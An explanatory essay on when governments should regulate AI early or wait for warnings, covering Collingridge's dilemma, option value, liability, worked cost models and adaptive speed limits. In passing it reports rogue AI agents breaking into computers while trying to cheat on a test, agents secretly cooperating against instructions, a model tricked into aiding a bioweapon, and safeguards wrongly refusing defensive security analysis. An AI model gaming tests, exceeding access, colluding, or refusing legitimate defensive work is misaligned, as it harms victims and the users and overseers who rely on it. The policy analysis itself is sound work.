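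Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The equations do not quite match this scheme, because in them the leader pays only if the system proves unsafe. If the leader were certain to lose the deposit by deploying without a certificate, the deposit could be much smaller, and in the example anything above 70 would be enough. But whoever held the deposits would need authority over both sides, and no one has that authority over the United States and China.

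### When a warning leads to the wrong response

People may also respond strongly to a warning but do the wrong thing. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies would argue that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say a more intelligent model would have detected the trick. Past shocks have led to both faster development and misplaced blame. The United States joined a space race after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and it invaded Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which Iraq had not carried out.

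Something similar began within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face had asked leading American models to help it analyse the attack, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the requests as hacking, so it turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model (one that anyone can download and run). The chip company Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for cyber defence. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models.

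The attack is poor evidence that open models protect anyone. *Highlights From The Discourse* explains that GLM-5.2 examined records only after the agents had completed the theft, and that it did not identify who was responsible. Safeguards that block defenders are still a problem, and open models are one way around it.

The economist Tyler Cowen drew partly on this episode in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). He suggested that the attack gave reason to worry more, because it came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, but also reason to worry less, because the Chinese defence seemed to work and nobody appeared to have been harmed. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, also found the lessons "more encouraging than people realize".

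*Highlights From The Discourse* disputes Cowen's last point, arguing that the first sign of a danger is often mild, as when the edge of a hurricane brings light rain. A harmless outcome is still some evidence against serious danger, but probably not much. Suppose a first break-in would harm nobody 70 per cent of the time if rogue agents are a serious danger, and 95 per cent of the time if they are not. The lack of harm should then multiply the odds of serious danger by about 0.74. If the break-in was also three times as likely in the dangerous case, the combined evidence still more than doubles the odds. The agents were also trying to cheat on a test, so the lack of injuries reflects their goal more than how well anyone stopped them.

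### Is "warning shot" a circular idea?

If a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation, as Gwern argues, a sceptic who promises to take AI risk seriously after one may mean only "I will be convinced by whatever convinces me". No amount of evidence would then oblige them to change their mind.

People who are worried about AI can make the same mistake. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. This makes it true by definition that a convincing warning shot would change policymakers' minds, whatever happens in the world. The eight conditions have a milder version of the problem. An observer can check whether an event was sudden without knowing how people reacted, but backlash is a reaction, and so part of the result the conditions are meant to predict.

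One way to limit disputes over warning signs is to specify them in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Analysts first list indicators, behaviours that would suggest a coming loss of control. They then look for indications, documented evidence that those behaviours have occurred. If a listed behaviour appears, a sceptic can still argue that it matters less than the analysts thought, but can't easily say that nobody had specified what to look for.

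The wording of the list matters. OpenAI wrote its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability long before July 2026, and Platformer reported that, after the attack, AI safety experts said the company's models had reached it. But the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and people can disagree about whether the attack met it. It is much easier to tell whether a model has entered another organisation's computers without permission.

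## When is it better to act early, and when to wait for evidence?

A government that has listed its warning signs in advance still has to decide whether to act before any of them appears. Acting early means relying partly on guesswork, but rules that come late may achieve nothing. Economists, lawyers and scholars of technology have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly with pollution, dams and dangerous products in mind.

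### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that millions of them would cause.

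*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares this dilemma with about 40 years of experience and finds that governments have often overcome it. When a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as a new kind of engine emitting gases whose effects chemists understand, regulation usually lags behind and then catches up. But the article counts this as a success only if the environment is resilient enough to withstand the delay.

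Governments have struggled more when a technology caused harm in a new way, as CFCs did by damaging the ozone layer. The article also lists AI among the technologies that are hard to control because each includes many activities with different risks. Some AI risks should therefore be easier to regulate early than others. For example, AI-assisted cyberattacks mostly exploit familiar kinds of software flaws, while agents secretly cooperating against their instructions are a much newer problem.

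Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma and did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect these remedies, which include keeping several technical options available, preferring systems that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions that people can later correct. An economy that relied on two or three AI models for essential work would find it very hard to switch one off, even with good evidence that it was dangerous.

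### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible decision needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing if left alone, an average of 8. A planner who must decide today would build the dam.

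Now suppose a study will reveal the valley's value within a year, and that waiting a year reduces the dam's value to 9. A planner who waits will keep the valley if it is worth 16 and otherwise build the dam, for an average of 12.5. Waiting without the study would yield only 9, so the information is worth 3.5. Economists call this the quasi-option value, the value of what people learn by putting off an irreversible step.

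Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, which can favour regulating early. But the same reasoning can favour delaying a rule. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for instance when companies buy equipment that has only one use. A start-up that closes because of a rule will not reopen if the government later repeals it. This reasoning therefore favours avoiding whichever mistake is harder to undo, which may be regulating too early or too late.

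How sure a government needs to be before it acts also depends on how long the damage would last. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models when best to adopt a pollution policy. In the model, it makes sense to act with less confidence about future costs if the pollutant disperses slowly. By analogy, a government should need less evidence to act to prevent the theft of a dangerous model than to correct a chatbot's bad advice, which the developer can fix with an update.

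### Lawsuits after harm or rules before it?

A government can set safety rules in advance or let victims sue after they are harmed, though the prospect of a lawsuit can also make a company careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations for choosing between the two approaches. The last column of the table applies them to frontier AI.

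| Consideration | What it favours | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk better | Liability, if companies know more than officials | Companies know far more |
| Whether the company could pay for the harm | Regulation, if it could not | No company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| Whether the company might escape a lawsuit | Regulation, if victims may not know whom to sue | Some victims of the 2026 break-ins had noticed nothing |
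| Cost of running the system | Liability, because courts act only after harm | Regulation may be affordable, since there are few frontier developers |

A company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss from a catastrophe can be much smaller than the expected harm to society. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. If victims have only an even chance of tracing the harm to the company, its expected loss falls to $250 million. The company then has no financial reason to spend $300 million on a precaution that would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

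Liability can also discourage useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after wider product liability became a prospect. Shavell concluded that governments often do best to combine liability with regulation. For AI, that would mean using lawsuits for harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to compensate, and regulation for the largest risks.

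### How much time does a reaction need?

Waiting for a sign can work only if this condition holds:

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to implement

The laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots each came about 19 months after the harm that prompted them, and the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures by another 18 months. If detection took three months, a similar response to a new danger would take 40 months. That would be fast enough for a danger four years away. But if AI progress became twice as fast, the same danger might arrive in two years, and the measures would be 16 months late.

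A government that already had the necessary powers and staff might need three months to detect the danger, two to decide and one to act. Governments can therefore react much faster later if they create emergency powers early, even powers they may never use.

### A worked example

A simple model shows when waiting is worth the risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI system will cause a harm of 1,000. A rule costing 20, including any benefits lost, would cut the harm to 400. The expected cost of acting now is 20 for the rule plus 5 per cent of 400, or 40 in total.

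If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real. Let *q* be the chance that, if the danger is real, a warning comes in time and people heed it. The government then adopts the rule, and the total loss is 420. Otherwise the loss is 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.05 × [420*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)] = 50 − 29*q*

Waiting is better than acting now only if *q*, the chance that a real danger gives a recognisable sign in time and people heed it, is above about 34 per cent. If a real danger gives a recognisable sign 80 per cent of the time, the sign comes early enough in 60 per cent of those cases, and people heed 60 per cent of the early signs, *q* is only 29 per cent. People who study AI risk disagree sharply about the true value of *q*.

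The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Acting now costs | Waiting costs | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 | 50 − 29*q* | 34% |
| Harm is 10,000, and the rule cuts it to 4,000 | 220 | 500 − 299*q* | 94% |
| Harm is 500, and the rule cuts it to 200 | 30 | 25 − 14*q* | Always better |
| Rule costs 10 | 30 | 50 − 29.5*q* | 68% |
| Rule costs 30 | 50 | 50 − 28.5*q* | 0% |
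| A late rule cuts the harm only to 700 | 40 | 50 − 14*q* | 71% |
| Waiting yields a better rule, which costs 10 and cuts the harm to 200 | 40 | 50 − 39.5*q* | 25% |
| A false warning appears 30% of the time if there is no danger | 40 | 55.7 − 29*q* | 54% |

If the harm were ten times as large, the government should wait only if it is almost certain to get a warning and act on it. The rule would not be worth adopting in advance if the harm were half as large. Much of the disagreement about early regulation is therefore about the size of the harm and the cost of the rule, and better warnings would not settle it.

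False warnings weaken the case for waiting, because a government that relies on warnings will sometimes adopt the rule when there is no danger. If a false warning were certain whenever there was no danger, the government would always end up adopting the rule, so it would do better to adopt it immediately.

### Should society adopt AI slowly?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows.

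Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduces the chance of danger to about 8 per cent. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

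In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, partly because it does more damage if it goes wrong. The faster growth it brings also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of it. This result holds only when the possible damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

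Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption. Gans instead assumes learning by doing, where harms come to light only through use, which can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose AI yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 40 in each period. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Adopting AI everywhere loses 4 on average in the first period but reveals whether it is harmful. If people can then abandon a harmful system, the second period is worth 5.85 on average (0.9 × 65 per cent × 10), and the overall gain is 1.85. If they cannot abandon it, they lose 7.6 on average over the two periods and would do better never to adopt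 it.

Developers can find some failures by using an AI model without launching it publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model and found failures that its tests had missed. But a small trial will probably miss rarer problems. If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, whereas a million users would produce about ten cases. Learning from wider use is therefore a good reason to release systems whose harms are small and reversible, but a poor reason to experiment with a system that might escape control, because nobody could end the experiment if it did.

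### How much evidence should governments demand?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to gather. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, written with help from more than 100 experts, deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

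In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Governor Gavin Newsom used similar reasoning when he vetoed California's SB 1047 that year, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to first establish what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

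Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can easily measure, and an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to study. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

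The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is always wrong. Doctors had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking killed people, whereas the evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe is much more indirect.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this sort. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

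The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues criticise them for not saying what regulators should do about either. SB 1047 combined precautionary rules with rules for gathering evidence, so Newsom's veto also blocked a duty to report dangerous autonomous behaviour, which could have provided some of the evidence he wanted.

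However, complying with process rules takes work. Outside risk assessments and regular monitoring reports require skilled staff, and a developer with 20 employees may have none to spare. Registration is less demanding, and Casper and colleagues fairly call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, since some companies would only do unnecessary paperwork.

### The case against early rules

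People who accept that AI is dangerous can still have good reasons to oppose early rules, because legislators may regulate the wrong thing. Several laws, including SB 53, cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from later refinements and from extra computing while a model answers, rather than from size alone. A threshold based on training may therefore miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, and says scientists used small technical advances to get around the bans.

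A bad rule can also be hard to remove, because auditors earn money from it, companies have already paid to comply, and officials are reluctant to admit a mistake. A bad rule may be worse than no rule if politicians can point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

When a rule delays or blocks an AI system, people can lose real benefits, even though nobody can identify who they are. If the system would have helped find a life-saving treatment a year earlier, some patients die waiting for it. Delay could also prolong the period of danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes economic models in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can shorten that period.

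A society that faces a 1 per cent risk of destruction each year for 50 years has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving. If faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5 per cent but ended the danger after 25 years, the chance would be 69 per cent. This benefit depends on growth adding little to the yearly risk. At 2.5 per cent a year over the same 25 years, the chance of survival would fall to 53 per cent.

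A national rule may move dangerous work elsewhere. If foreign rivals in the worked example took over half of the activity that the rule prevented, the rule would cut the harm only to 700. Acting now would then cost 55, more than the 50 expected from doing nothing. This is the most serious objection to strict limits in one country, but it hardly applies to a duty to report incidents, which does little to slow a company down.

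Large companies may also use regulation to keep out smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, which is the "regulatory capture" that David Sacks alleged. The same companies can also capture regulation by lobbying for weak rules or none.

Most of these problems would remain if governments waited. Legislators who write a rule in the weeks after a disaster may choose an even worse target, and companies will lobby them then too. The objections are strongest against rules that are expensive, detailed and hard to repeal, and fairly weak against rules that mainly collect information or prepare for an emergency.

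### How common are false alarms?

Fewer early warnings seem to have been false alarms than critics claimed, which weakens the case for ignoring them. In the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a harmless product or activity. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question, and in some, no regulation had followed.

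The four false alarms out of 88 cases, less than 5 per cent, don't show how often early action turns out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner found their cases in publications alleging overreaction, many of them by critics of precaution. These critics had every reason to choose their best examples, so it is striking that so few held up. But nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in total, or how many needless ones went unnoticed. Excluding unresolved cases also keeps the number of false alarms low. The volumes' main case studies, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, cannot provide this rate either, because the agency chose them as examples of warnings that people had ignored for too long.

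False alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. Producers had to put a cancer warning on saccharin from 1977 until 2000, by which time scientists had concluded that the tumours in rats did not indicate a risk to people.

A sound policy can still produce many false alarms. In the worked example, adopting the rule in advance is better than never adopting it if the chance of danger is above 3.3 per cent. A government that adopted 30 such rules, each where the chance of danger was just above that level, should expect about 29 of them to look unnecessary afterwards.

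Past proposals are also hard to judge by their results. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. The paper was written in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, though that attack did only limited damage. But a disaster with a 5 per cent chance of happening usually doesn't happen, so its absence is weak evidence that the danger was too small to justify a pause.

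### Between acting and waiting

A government can pay to be better informed. In the worked example, if *q* is 20 per cent, waiting costs 44.2 and acting now costs 40. If the government spent 3 on monitoring and emergency powers that raised *q* to 60 per cent, waiting would cost 35.6 including that spending, which is less than either. The process rules that Casper and colleagues favour are therefore valuable in their own right, provided that the information reaches someone who can act on it.

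It can also adopt a rule that expires. Suppose the rule's cost of 20 is spread evenly over ten years and, if the technology is harmless, a review after three years has an even chance of showing this. Repealing the rule then would save 14, which reduces the expected cost of acting now from 40 to about 33. Waiting would be better only if *q* were above 57 per cent. This assumes that the review never clears a dangerous technology by mistake.

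If a rule due for review lapses automatically, its opponents can end it by delaying the vote on renewal, and if it continues automatically, its supporters can keep it the same way. When the danger could be irreversible, it makes sense to keep the rule until a regulator publishes evidence against it. When the harm is minor, it makes sense to let the rule lapse by default.

Regulators can also allow supervised trials, often called regulatory sandboxes. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports some evidence that countries using them for financial technology became more attractive to new firms. But countries that welcome such firms may be more likely to set up trials, so the trials may not be the cause.

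Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives from use and from the passage of time. For example, it might let a company double the number of agents it runs this year, then permit another doubling only if this year's results are reassuring.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, companies tend to take too much risk because they bear only part of the harm or receive an unusually large share of the gains. A company that goes slower than the cap has probably learned something worrying, and its caution also benefits society. A company that wants to go faster must stop at the cap. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company will learn or how much risk it wants to take. It is also the only such policy the regulator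 would never have reason to abandon later.

The proof assumes that the regulator can see how far a company has scaled up and can enforce the cap perfectly. Neither assumption holds for frontier AI, where much of the riskiest work happens inside companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the limits should be or who should set them.

Governments can also write rules that tighten when a specified warning sign appears, as companies do with if-then commitments. Mengesha and colleagues call this approach "monitor-and-adapt", in contrast to "predict-then-act", and say Dutch flood planners and financial supervisors already use it. They warn that people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it, and that such disagreement has blocked coordinated action on climate change. To reduce this risk, a law could use an observable event as the trigger, name the official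 who decides whether it has happened, and bring the stricter rule into force if that official misses a set deadline.

The trigger must also meet the timing condition. If a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place, the trigger must come at least 12 months before the danger. If AI progress doubled in speed, a trigger chosen to give 12 months' notice would give only six. The government would then have to choose an earlier trigger or do the slow work, such as hiring staff and testing shutdown procedures, before the trigger occurs.
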